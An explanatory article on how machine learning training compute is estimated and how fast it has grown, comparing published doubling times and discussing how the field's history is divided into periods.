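# Growth in machine learning's training compute and paper counts, and how the field's history is divided into periods

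## What do training compute, publication volume and research periods mean?

In machine learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program acquires a skill by adjusting numbers to fit data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Two common proxies for the field's growth are training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to produce a single model, and publication volume, the number of papers published in a given period. Researchers and historians divide the field's history into periods, such as the deep learning era, which many accounts begin in 2012 with the image-recognition network AlexNet. They often cite one or both measurements as a reason for the division.

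### Training and its cost in arithmetic

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers. The computer runs the model on an example, compares the output with the correct answer, works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. It then repeats this with more examples.

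A model might have a single weight, which it multiplies by the input to get its output. If the weight starts at 2, the input is 3 and the correct answer is 12, the model outputs 6. If the error is the square of the difference, its slope with respect to the weight is 2 × (6 − 12) × 3 = −36, so a slightly larger weight would give a smaller error. Subtracting 0.01 times the slope from the weight raises it to 2.36 and the output to 7.08, which is closer to 12. Computing the new weight took six arithmetic operations.

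Real models have far more weights. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) wrote in their review *Deep Learning* that a typical system may have hundreds of millions of weights and hundreds of millions of labelled examples. Suppose a model has 100 million weights and uses each one in one multiplication and one addition per example. Producing outputs for 100 million examples then takes 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations, not counting the work of correcting the weights. The arithmetic grows with the number of weights times the number of examples, so doubling both roughly quadruples it.

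Deep learning is machine learning that uses neural networks that have many layers. A neural network is a model that passes its input through layers of simple calculations, with each layer working on the output of the one before.

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is a single operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in floating-point form, the computer's version of scientific notation, which uses a fixed number of digits and an exponent. The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the European Union's AI Act's slightly wider definition, "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers", which also includes storing a value. FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP/s measures speed, the number of operations a chip performs each second. A chip running steadily at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s performs about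 8.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP in a day.

Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model, and by convention it normally covers only the final training run. Developers often train a system several times to settle choices such as the number of layers, and their papers often leave those trials out. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) therefore recorded only the final run in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), a summary of the same study from a research organisation that tracks AI trends, attributes the choice mainly to what researchers can measure. The convention understates the compute used to develop a model, and it excludes the compute used to run the model afterwards. It affects growth rates less. If trial runs always used, say, twice as much compute as the final run,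 leaving them out would change every figure by the same factor and leave the growth rate unchanged. The growth rate would be distorted only if that ratio changed over the years.

Measuring a trend also requires choosing which models to include. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* uses a database of notable models, meaning those that are highly cited, state of the art, historically important or widely used. Frontier models are those in the database that were among the ten largest by training compute when they were released. Training compute may grow at different rates in the two sets.

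### Counting papers

Papers are easier to count than arithmetic operations, but publication volume depends on what counts as a paper. Suppose a team posts a preprint on arXiv, a public repository. A preprint is a paper made public without waiting for peer review, in which other researchers judge a paper before publication. The team then submits the paper to one conference, which rejects it, and to another, which accepts it. Two databases of scientific literature list the accepted version, and one of them also lists the preprint. This one piece of research adds one to a count of preprints, two to a count of submissions, one to a count of accepted papers and three to a raw count of database records.

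Each count can also grow without researchers writing more papers. The number of preprints rises if researchers who used to wait for a conference start posting preprints first, and the number of accepted papers rises if a conference accepts a larger share of submissions.

Training compute is measured for a single model and publication volume for a whole field, so one can grow without the other. The number of papers can double in a year when the largest model stays the same size, and a company can train a model ten times larger than any before it and publish one paper or none.

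### Growth rates and doubling times

Both quantities have grown roughly exponentially over long stretches, which means that they multiply by about the same factor in each equal interval of time. If a quantity starts at *y*<sub>0</sub> and grows by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years it is *y*<sub>0</sub> × *g*<sup>*t*</sup>. The doubling time is the value of *t* at which *g*<sup>*t*</sup> equals 2. Taking logarithms and converting years to months gives

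doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln *g*

where ln is the natural logarithm. Running the formula backwards, a quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2<sup>12/*d*</sup> a year.

Three published figures illustrate the conversion between annual growth and doubling time. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, puts the growth of training compute for frontier language models at 5× a year since 2020. The natural logarithm of 5 is 1.609, so the doubling time is 12 × 0.693 / 1.609, or 5.2 months. For notable models of all kinds between 2010 and May 2024, Epoch AI found growth of 4.1× a year. The logarithm of 4.1 is 1.411, so the doubling time is 5.9 months. Sevilla and colleagues found that training compute doubled every 21.3 months before 2010. That is 12 / 21.3, or 0.563, doublings a year, and 2<sup>0.563</sup> is 1.48, so compute grew about 1.5×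 a year.

A third way to express the same thing is in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year, which is the base-10 logarithm of *g*.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 5.2 months | 0.70 | about 10 million× |
| 4.1× | 5.9 months | 0.61 | about 1.3 million× |
| 1.48× | 21.3 months | 0.17 | about 50× |

Even a small difference in doubling time matters over ten years. From the same starting point, a trend that doubles every 5.2 months ends up seven times as high as one that doubles every 5.9 months. Rounding has similar effects. Sevilla and colleagues give their pre-2010 rate both as a doubling time of 21.3 months and as 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, but converting the rounded 0.2 gives a doubling time of 18 months.

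### Why an exponential curve seems to bend

On a chart where equal distances on the vertical axis stand for equal amounts, exponential growth looks like a long flat stretch followed by a sudden climb. The position of the corner between them depends on how the chart is drawn, so it isn't evidence that something changed at that moment.

On a linear chart scaled to the latest value, a quantity that grows fivefold every year appears to take off about two years before the chart ends, whatever year that is. The curve is at 20% of the chart's height one year before the end, 4% two years before, and 0.8% three years before, which looks like zero. The take-off therefore seems to come in 2018 on a chart that ends in 2020, but in 2024 on a chart of the same steady growth that runs to 2026, where 2018 lies on the flat part. A quantity that grows 1.48× a year reaches 4% of the height about eight years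 before the end, so its apparent take-off is further back, but it also shifts when the chart is extended.

Stretching the curve vertically by a factor of five is the same as sliding it one year to the left, because 5 × 5<sup>*t*</sup> = 5<sup>*t*+1</sup>. Every part of an exponential curve is a scaled copy of every other part, so no point on it is special.

In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) criticised the inventor Ray Kurzweil for writing of a "knee" in the exponential curves of technology, because the knee moves towards the future or the past as one changes the vertical scale. The writer Kevin Kelly made a similar case in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, with charts by Philip Winston. In the first chart, the curve is almost vertical at its right-hand edge. When Winston extended the curve by ten years, that part looked flat and a new vertical part appeared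 at the new edge. Modis and Kelly were both disputing forecasts of runaway technological change, but their point about the knee is arithmetic and holds whether or not the forecasts are right.

A logarithmic vertical axis solves this problem. Equal distances on it stand for equal factors, so the step from 10 to 100 is as tall as the step from 1,000 to 10,000. The logarithm of *y*<sub>0</sub> × *g*<sup>*t*</sup> is log *y*<sub>0</sub> + *t* × log *g*, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line with slope log *g*, and a change in the growth rate appears as a change in slope. A bend on an ordinary axis is therefore not evidence of a new period.

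Logarithmic axes can also mislead readers. *The exponential growth bias in graphs* reports an experiment with participants from the humanities and the formal sciences. Ordinary axes misled them when they predicted exponential growth, and logarithmic axes misled them when they described what a graph showed. A logarithmic axis is still the right choice for finding a change in the growth rate, but a small vertical distance on it can represent a factor of a hundred.

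Researchers usually measure a growth rate with a log-linear fit, which is the straight line closest to the logarithms of the data points. The slope gives the growth rate for the years the data cover, but it is weak evidence of how long the growth will last. Modis argued that natural growth eventually follows an S-curve, which flattens as it nears a ceiling, and calculated that an S-curve and the matching exponential differ by only 15% when the S-curve has reached 13% of its ceiling. A good exponential fit to data from before that point therefore does not show which of the two curves the growth is following.

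### What a boundary between periods can mark

Periodisation is the division of a history into named periods, with a reason for each boundary. Historians seldom choose a boundary just because it is a round number. Eric Hobsbawm's "long nineteenth century" runs from the French Revolution in 1789 to the outbreak of war in 1914, because the developments Hobsbawm wanted to treat together fell between those events. In machine learning, a single "dividing year" often separates one period from the next, and it can stand for three different things.

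One kind of change is in the growth rate, which makes the line on a logarithmic axis steeper or shallower but does not break it. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a collection of historical cases from the research group AI Impacts, includes book production in Western Europe, whose doubling time fell from 104 years to 43 shortly after the invention of the printing press.

A boundary can also mark a jump in level, after which growth may well continue at the old rate from a higher starting point. AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years early it arrives. If progress has run at 2 units a year and a new invention adds 200 units in five years, it has delivered 100 years of progress in 5, a jump of 95 years. By this measure, the first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, put the speed of sending a message across the ocean more than 2,000 years ahead of its earlier trend. The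 measure depends heavily on the earlier rate, so even large jumps in training compute, which grows quickly, can equal only a few years of progress. A tenfold jump equals 5.9 years on a trend that doubles every 21.3 months, but only 1.4 years on a trend of 5× a year. The smallest jump that AI Impacts calls "moderate" is ten years, which on the faster trend would require a nearly ten-million-fold increase.

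The remaining possibility is a change in how research is done, meaning the methods and machines people use and the results they find convincing. This can happen without any change in the trends in training compute or paper counts. Sevilla and colleagues divide the history of training compute into three eras, and they chose 2010 as the start of their deep learning era largely from evidence about practice, such as the use of graphics processors to train large models.

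Standard statistics can separate a change in rate from a jump. The usual before-and-after regression, as *Effect size quantification for interrupted time series analysis* sets it out, is

E(*Y*) = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub>*t* + β<sub>2</sub>*X* + β<sub>3</sub>(*t* − *t*\*)*X*

where E(*Y*) is the expected value of the quantity at time *t*, and *X* is 0 before the date *t*\* and 1 from then on. The starting level is β<sub>0</sub> and the slope before the date is β<sub>1</sub>. The jump is β<sub>2</sub>, and the change in slope is β<sub>3</sub>. Suppose *Y* is the base-10 logarithm of training compute. A trend that speeds up from 0.2 to 0.7 orders of magnitude a year without a jump has β<sub>3</sub> = 0.5 and β<sub>2</sub> = 0, while a hundredfold jump with no change of pace has β<sub>2</sub> = 2 and β<sub>3</sub> = 0. The date *t*\* is the break point. The equation has no term for research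 practice, and evidence of that kind has to come from the papers themselves.

### What people use periods for

Teachers and textbook writers use periods to organize a large body of work, and approximate boundaries do little harm for that purpose. A student who learns that deep learning took over "around 2012" has learned something useful even if the date is off by two years.

The date matters more to forecasters, who use periods to decide which data to fit. Epoch AI found that training compute for notable models released from 2010 to June 2020 grew 3.2× a year, and that the rate was 4.1× when the data extended to May 2024. Over ten years, projections from the two rates differ by a factor of twelve. A forecaster who believes that a new period has begun has a reason to discard the older data, but the forecast then depends on that belief being correct.

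Reviewers of the scientific literature use a dividing year to keep a search manageable. If they cover only papers from 2012 onwards, for example, they have much less to read, but they assume that nothing earlier bears on the question.

The dividing year matters most in before-and-after studies. The researcher extends the earlier trend past that year to estimate what would have happened without the change, and treats the gap between that line and the data as the change's effect. If the change came two years before the chosen dividing year, the "before" data already include some of its effect, and the estimate is wrong even when every figure in the dataset is right.

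## How is the compute used to train a model estimated?

Most training-compute figures are estimates, because developers seldom publish the number. When a paper does report it, Epoch AI copies it into its database. Otherwise, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation* page, its staff use one of two main methods. They count the operations that the model's design and data require, or they multiply the speed of the hardware by how long it ran. They prefer counting when they have enough detail, because the hardware method usually depends on a guess about how much of the chips' capacity was used.

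### Counting operations

The estimate starts by counting the operations in a forward pass, in which the model processes one example. This takes about two operations per connection, a multiplication and an addition.

Training also needs a backward pass, which finds the slope of the error for each weight. This costs about twice as much as the forward pass, because the computer calculates two sets of slopes at every layer. It uses one set to adjust the layer's weights and passes the other back to the layer before. Each set takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so the total is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 operations per connection for each example:

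training compute ≈ 6 × connections × training examples × passes through the data

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that uses nearly every weight once for each token. A token is a word or part of a word. The number of connections is then roughly the number of parameters, and the formula becomes

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where a token counts again each time the model trains on it. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. That gives 6 × (1.75 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (3 × 10<sup>11</sup>), or 3.15 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Epoch AI lists 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup>. (The one-weight example in the previous section also took six operations, but that is a coincidence.)

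The shortcut fails when a network's number of connections differs from its number of parameters. Many image-recognition networks apply the same small set of parameters at every position in an image, so they have far more connections than parameters. In a "mixture-of-experts" model, each token passes through only some parts of the network, so only the parameters in those parts count toward the estimate.

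A more careful estimate adds up the operations layer by layer. Epoch AI does this for the original transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. The model's forward pass takes about 3.1 × 10<sup>8</sup> operations per token. Multiplying by three for the full training calculation, then by 25,000 tokens in each of 300,000 steps, gives 7.0 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP. The shortcut, applied to all 213 million parameters, gives 9.6 × 10<sup>18</sup>. The shortcut's result is higher mainly because it includes about 62 million parameters in tables that turn words into lists of numbers, and looking up an entry in these tables takes almost no arithmetic.

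Errors can also arise because some papers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, while Epoch AI counts two. Copying a figure from one of these papers unchanged would halve the estimate. Epoch AI also does not adjust for precision, so it counts an operation on 16-bit numbers the same as one on 32-bit numbers, although the 16-bit operation needs fewer hardware resources.

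### Multiplying hardware by time

The second method needs no knowledge of the model's design:

training compute ≈ number of chips × running time × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the most FLOP/s the chip can reach in the number format used for training. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Epoch AI puts typical utilisation at 30–50% for large training runs spread over many chips. In a guide to both methods, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues recommended assuming 30% for large language models and 40% for other models.

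Epoch AI's worked example is the large version of ImageGPT, an image-generating model from OpenAI. OpenAI reported that training took roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning the equivalent of one Nvidia V100 chip running for 2,500 days. A day has 86,400 seconds, and the V100's peak speed with 16-bit numbers is 1.25 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s. At 30% utilisation, the estimate is

2,500 × 86,400 × (1.25 × 10<sup>14</sup>) × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP

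OpenAI supplied only the type of chip and the number of chip-days. Epoch AI assumed the utilisation and the number format, basing its choice of format on the fact that a major company was training the model in 2020. At 50% utilisation, the estimate would be two-thirds higher, at 1.35 × 10<sup>22</sup>.

Meta published enough detail about its language model Llama 2-70B for Epoch AI's *Records* page to show both methods. Counting operations gives 6 × 70 billion parameters × 2 trillion tokens, or 8.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. The hardware method uses 1.72 million chip-hours at a peak of 3.12 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s and an assumed 40% utilisation, which gives 7.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. The estimates differ by 9%, and would agree if utilisation were 43.5%. This is good evidence that the methods work when a developer publishes the details, but much weaker evidence that they work for other models.

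### When developers publish too little

Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director and the 2022 study's first author, said in Filan's interview *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* that leading laboratories had become more reluctant to share details. Without those details, researchers have to rely on leaks, guesses about a company's hardware, or the model's test scores.

To estimate compute from scores, Epoch AI collects models whose compute it knows and fits a curve for each benchmark, or standard test, that relates score to compute. It then reads the new model's compute off each curve from the model's score. For Google's Gemini Ultra, Sevilla's team made one estimate this way and another from the chips Google probably had and the likely length of the training run. The results were similar, and the team settled on about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which Sevilla said could be off by a factor of five.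 Because score-based estimates already assume a relation between compute and scores, they can't serve as evidence that more compute raises scores, and Epoch AI advises leaving them out of analyses of that question.

Compute estimates can span a wide range even when there is good information about the hardware. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. The two high figures together give 4.6 times as many chip-days as the two low ones, before any assumption about utilisation.

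Epoch AI labels each record by its uncertainty, and each label stands for a 90% confidence interval. The last column below converts the error into time, using Epoch AI's figure of 5× growth a year for frontier language models.

| Label | Error in either direction | Typical case | Equivalent on a trend of 5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | up to 3× | the developer reports everything, or only utilisation is missing | 8 months |
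| Likely | up to 10× | MedBERT, a medical model whose developers reported the chip and the time but not the number format | 17 months |
| Speculative | up to 31× | GPT-4, for which Epoch AI relied on second-hand reports | 26 months |

Epoch AI has a training-compute figure for 1,429 of the 3,731 models in its database, or 38%. That share covers all years together, so it doesn't show how many of the leading models of 2026 have a disclosed or estimable figure. Evidence from earlier years suggests that some important models lack estimates. In *Tracking large-scale AI models*, Rahman, Owen and You (2024) identified 81 models above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and another 86 that might exceed it but lacked confirmed details. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is missing from an Epoch AI table of notable models with compute estimates that runs to September 2025. In *Please Report Your Compute*,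 Epoch AI asked developers to publish their training compute routinely, partly so that researchers could separate the effect of scale from that of better algorithms.

### Which models enter the database

The 2022 study began with 123 models. Each model had to learn from data, come with experimental results and advance the state of the art. Each also had to meet at least one notability criterion, such as more than 1,000 citations or historical importance.

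The current rules, in Epoch AI's *Inclusion* page, admit any model that someone actually trained and reliably documented. A model counts as notable if it meets at least one of these conditions:

- more than 5,000 citations
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or above 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is higher
- more than a million monthly users
- the best performance at the time on a recognised benchmark or another task of real interest
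- comparable historical significance
- a judgement by Epoch AI's staff that it is as notable as the models above.

These rules favour large models. The cost condition selects models partly by their training compute, which is the quantity the trend is meant to measure. When a developer released several sizes of a model, Epoch AI also prefers the one that used the most compute.

Recent models are the hardest to judge, because a paper published last year has had little time to collect thousands of citations. For models from 2020 onwards, Sevilla and colleagues therefore used what they called "a subjective selection". The database also has few old models. In June 2026 it held 1,801 language models from 2018 onwards but only 215 models of any kind from before 2010, and Epoch AI found most of the older ones in textbooks and reviews.

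As with uncounted trial runs, a bias towards large models distorts a growth rate only if the bias changes over time. Sevilla and colleagues thought their preference for notable models made their doubling times too long, because training compute seemed to be growing more slowly for the largest recent models than for the rest. The newer cost condition could instead make doubling times too short. Very few early models cost a million dollars to train, so the condition adds expensive models mostly at the recent end of the trend line, which makes the line steeper.

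### How errors affect a trend

Sevilla and colleagues tested how much errors in the compute estimates affected their results by multiplying each estimate by a random number between ½ and 2. They chose that range because different estimation methods, applied to the same few papers, had differed by up to about a factor of two. They combined this with a bootstrap, which draws a new sample from the original models, allowing some to appear more than once and others not at all. They refitted the trend on 1,000 such samples and reported the range that contained the middle 95% of the results. For the pre-2010 doubling time, estimated at 21.3 months, the range was 17.0 to 29.3 months.

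Random errors of this size matter little when the trend covers many orders of magnitude, because they scatter the points around the line without changing its slope. Resampling would not reveal errors that grow over time, however. If researchers estimated compute correctly in 2010 but overestimated it by a factor of three in 2020, with the error growing steadily in between, their annual growth factor would be about 12% too high. Leading developers now disclose less, which makes such errors harder to rule out. A factor of two is also smaller than the threefold error that Epoch AI now allows for even its most reliable records.

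Model dates add a smaller uncertainty. Epoch AI dates a model by its public release because outsiders often don't know when training began. If compute grows 5× a year, a three-month delay in release moves a model as far from the trend line as a 50% error in its compute estimate. Delays affect the estimated growth rate only if companies change how long they wait to release models.

### The revised figure for AlphaGo Zero

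The published estimate of AlphaGo Zero's training compute has changed by far more than these error ranges. AlphaGo Zero, which Google's AI laboratory DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Sevilla and colleagues cited a 2021 analysis in which Alex Lyzhov found that GPT-3 had used only 1.5 times as much training compute as AlphaGo Zero. That puts AlphaGo Zero at about 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. In April 2024, Rahman and colleagues still placed both it and the related program AlphaGo Master above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

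The later Epoch AI table lists AlphaGo Master at 3.4 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP and AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10<sup>20</sup>, the latter about 1/300 of the early estimate. GPT-3 now appears to have used almost 500 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, compared with 1.5 times under the earlier estimates. The table gives no reason for the change, and Epoch AI's *Changelog*, which lists revisions to the database's documentation between June 2024 and July 2025, doesn't mention it.

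The revision changes which model counts as the first trained with more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Rahman and colleagues named the two AlphaGo programs, from 2017. In the later table, the first is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, from October 2019. Anyone who cites AlphaGo as the start of a new era in training compute should therefore say which version of the data they used.

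### What the final training run leaves out

An estimate of the compute used in a model's final training run leaves out trial runs, failed runs and models that developers never release. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that 9.6% of this went to the final runs of released models. They found shares of 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that had disclosed their spending when they went public. Final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

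The convention of counting only the final training run matters most when the final run and the total move in opposite directions, as they probably did with GPT-5. OpenAI had used roughly 100 times more training compute for each whole-numbered generation of GPT. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5's final run was very likely smaller than that of GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development was meanwhile growing from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so the total compute used to develop GPT-5 was probably larger than for GPT-4.5.

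Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI had moved its effort to post-training. Language models first go through pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Developers then refine the model in post-training, often with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Until recently, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, they found ways to get much more out of post-training, and Epoch AI estimated that these could cut the pretraining needed for a given performance roughly tenfold. In its example, a developer that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get the same performance by spending $20 million on pretraining and still $2 million on post-training.

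Epoch AI counts post-training as part of the final training run, but multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of pretraining tokens leaves it out. The resulting error was about 1% when pretraining used 100 times as much compute as post-training, and it grows as developers shift compute to reinforcement learning.

Synthetic data, meaning training examples generated by another model, are harder to classify. Epoch AI asked whether a small model's total should include the compute used to train the larger model that wrote its data. Generating the data can also take a lot of compute. The larger model uses about two operations per parameter to generate a token, and the smaller model uses about six per parameter to train on it. If the larger model has ten times as many parameters, generating each token takes more than three times as much compute as training on it once.

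Training compute also excludes the compute used to run a model after release. Running a model requires only the forward pass, so it takes about a third as much compute per token as training. GPT-3 would match its training compute after processing about 900 billion tokens, three times the number it trained on. According to the reports Epoch AI drew on, OpenAI spent $1.8 billion in 2024 on compute for running its models, over three times what Epoch AI estimates it spent on the final training runs that produced them.

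## How fast has training compute grown?

Training compute for notable models has grown 4–5× a year since 2010, up from about 1.5× a year in the decades before. Published estimates for different periods between 2012 and 2021 range from a doubling every 3.4 months (11.5× a year) to a doubling every two years or more (at most 1.4× a year). They differ mostly because studies include different models and use different start and end dates.

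### Early estimates from small samples

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez published the 3.4-month doubling time in OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 post that later studies cite as *AI and Compute*. The first version of the post, which AI Impacts quotes, gave 3.5 months. Amodei and Hernandez looked for well-known systems that had used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough detail for an estimate. Sevilla and colleagues count 15 systems in the sample, which covers 2012 to 2018. Compute rose by a factor of 300,000 from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, or about 18 doublings in five years. If it had doubled every 18 months, it would have grown only 12-fold.

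Amodei and Hernandez aimed to estimate each model's training compute to within a factor of two or three. For AlexNet, counting operations gave 4.7 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP and the hardware method gave 5.0 × 10<sup>17</sup>. The small sample was a bigger weakness than the imprecision of the estimates, because with only 15 models, one or two extreme ones can change the slope of the trend substantially.

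In 2019, OpenAI published an addendum by Girish Sastry and colleagues that extended the record back to 1959 and the perceptron, an early neural network. Across ten older papers, training compute doubled about every two years, roughly the rate at which the number of transistors on a chip doubles under Moore's law. The addendum divided the record at 2012 into a first era, when compute grew at about that rate, and a modern era, when it grew much faster. The booms and busts in AI investment hardly showed in the data. Because the older papers gave few details of their computers, Sastry's team aimed only for the right order of magnitude.

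In *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021), Alex Lyzhov added seven newer models and found that the fast growth had stopped. Lyzhov calculated that the compute used in the largest training run had doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018 but less than once between 2018 and 2021. Staying on OpenAI's trend line would have required a training run about 100 times as large as GPT-3's, costing $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

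*AI and Compute*, a 2022 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), took the opposite view, that the 3.4-month doubling had continued "more or less uninterrupted from AlexNet to GPT-3". The report's own figures don't support this. CSET put GPT-3's compute at 600,000 times AlexNet's, which is 19 doublings in 92 months, or one every 4.8 months. Doubling every 3.4 months would have multiplied compute by about 140 million over the same period.

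### Estimates from larger samples

Sevilla and colleagues analyzed 123 machine learning systems, about three times as many as any earlier study. They found that training compute doubled every 21.3 months from 1952 to 2010, based on 19 models. From 2010 to 2022, they found that it doubled every 5.7 months, or grew 4.3× a year, excluding a group of unusually large models. Including those models gives a doubling time of 5.6 months.

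The same paper gives the pre-2010 doubling time as 20 months in its abstract and 18 in its conclusion. Both are rounded versions of the same result, and 21.3 months is the most accurate figure. The fitted line rises from 3 × 10<sup>4</sup> FLOP in 1952 to 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> in 2010. Doubling every 18 months over that period would have produced more than 60 times as much growth.

Training compute grew at similar rates in the two largest fields after 2009, doubling every 6.0 months for vision models and every 4.8 months for language models. The 13 game-playing systems showed no clear trend, and the 95% range for their growth rate extended down to zero.

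By 2024, Epoch AI had three times as many compute estimates. It estimated that training compute grew 4.1× a year for notable models between 2010 and May 2024 (90% confidence interval 3.7× to 4.6×) and 5.3× a year for frontier models (4.9× to 5.7×). For notable language models, it grew 9.5× a year from June 2017 (7.4× to 12.2×). Training compute for individual companies' largest models grew at rates similar to the frontier's, about 5× a year at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and 7× at Meta. Epoch AI recommended summarising these rates as 4× to 5× a year.

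More recent figures are close to that range. Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard shows training compute for frontier language models growing 5× a year since 2020, and Epoch AI elsewhere gives a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. Our World in Data, a research publisher that charts Epoch AI's database, reported in December 2026 that training compute for notable models of all kinds had grown 4.3× a year since 2010.

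Epoch AI also has a page on notable models that gives two rates for what seems to be the same trend. The headline rate is 4.4× a year, while the results table gives 4.7×, with an interval of 4.3× to 5.2×, from a fit to 428 models. The page doesn't explain the difference, which may be left over from an update. The headline rate lies inside the interval, so the two don't conflict statistically, but over ten years 4.7× a year gives nearly twice as much growth as 4.4×. The table is the better source because it includes the sample and interval.

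| Source | Models | Window | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | 15 high-compute systems | 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 11.5× |
| OpenAI, 2019 addendum | 10 older papers | 1959–2012 | about 2 years | 1.4× |
| Lyzhov, 2021 | the largest training runs | 2018–2020 | more than 2 years | less than 1.4× |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | 19 models | 1952–2010 | 21.3 months | 1.48× |
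| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | 72 models, without the largest | 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3× |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | notable models | 2010–May 2024 | 5.9 months | 4.1× |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | frontier models | 2010–May 2024 | 5.0 months | 5.3× |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | notable language models | June 2017–May 2024 | 3.7 months | 9.5× |
| Epoch AI, results table | 428 notable models | 2010–September 2025 | 5.4 months | 4.7× |
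| Epoch AI, November 2026 | frontier language models | since 2020 | 5.2 months | 5× |

### Why the answers differ

Sevilla and colleagues tested how the choice of years affects the doubling time in their own data. Using only the 31 models from September 2012 to December 2017, roughly the period OpenAI covered, they found a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's 3.4. Extending the period to February 2022 added 62 models and raised the doubling time to 5.7 months. They used the same method and database both times, so the choice of years alone can account for most of the gap between the two studies.

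The doubling time for the later years alone was 4.5 months, so the combined doubling time is longer than that of either part. This is possible because the line fitted to the early years ends at about 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, while the line fitted to the later years starts at about 5 × 10<sup>19</sup>, 20 times lower. The early window ended with DeepMind's very large Go programs, and the later one included many ordinary models. The drop between the two lines makes a single line through all the data shallower than either of them.

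The samples are also small enough for chance to affect the estimates. The 95% range for the early window is 2.8 to 6.2 months, which includes the full window's 5.7 months. OpenAI's estimate uses only 15 systems, so it must be at least as uncertain.

AlphaGo Zero helped push OpenAI's and Lyzhov's results in opposite directions. A point far above the trend makes a fitted line steeper if it comes at the end of the window and flatter if it comes at the start. OpenAI's window ended with AlphaGo Zero, and Lyzhov's slow period began just after it. In 2024, Epoch AI found the same effect among frontier models. Its estimate of growth since 2018 was 3.3× a year with AlphaGo Zero and its sister program AlphaGo Master, and 4.2× without them.

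If the revised estimate of 6.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP for AlphaGo Zero is right, compute rose about 1,400-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, not 300,000-fold. In Epoch AI's later table, the model that used the most compute in those years is GNMT, a Google translation system from September 2016, at 6.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. OpenAI's estimate for GNMT was almost the same.

From AlexNet to GNMT, training compute doubled every 3.5 months, so OpenAI's rate still describes the growth of the largest runs between 2012 and 2016. Over the next three years, the record only about tripled, reaching 2.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP with Nvidia's Megatron-BERT in September 2019. GPT-3 raised it 14-fold eight months later. The revised data therefore still show a slowdown like the one Lyzhov described, but it began earlier and had ended before Lyzhov wrote. Rates between pairs of record-setting models can vary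 this much because each depends on just two estimates, and Sevilla and colleagues warned that outliers tend to dominate any trend in records.

The measured growth rate depends as much on the choice of models as on the choice of years. Training compute for language models grew 9.5× a year partly because they started far behind other models. GPT-1, which OpenAI released in June 2018, used 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, while the largest image model, from a month earlier, had used nearly 500 times as much. Two years later, GPT-3 used 17,000 times as much as GPT-1. Epoch AI found that growth among the ten largest language models slowed to about 5× a year around mid-2020, once they had caught up with the largest models of any kind. Projecting the 9.5× rate into the future would mean assuming that this catch-up growth continues.

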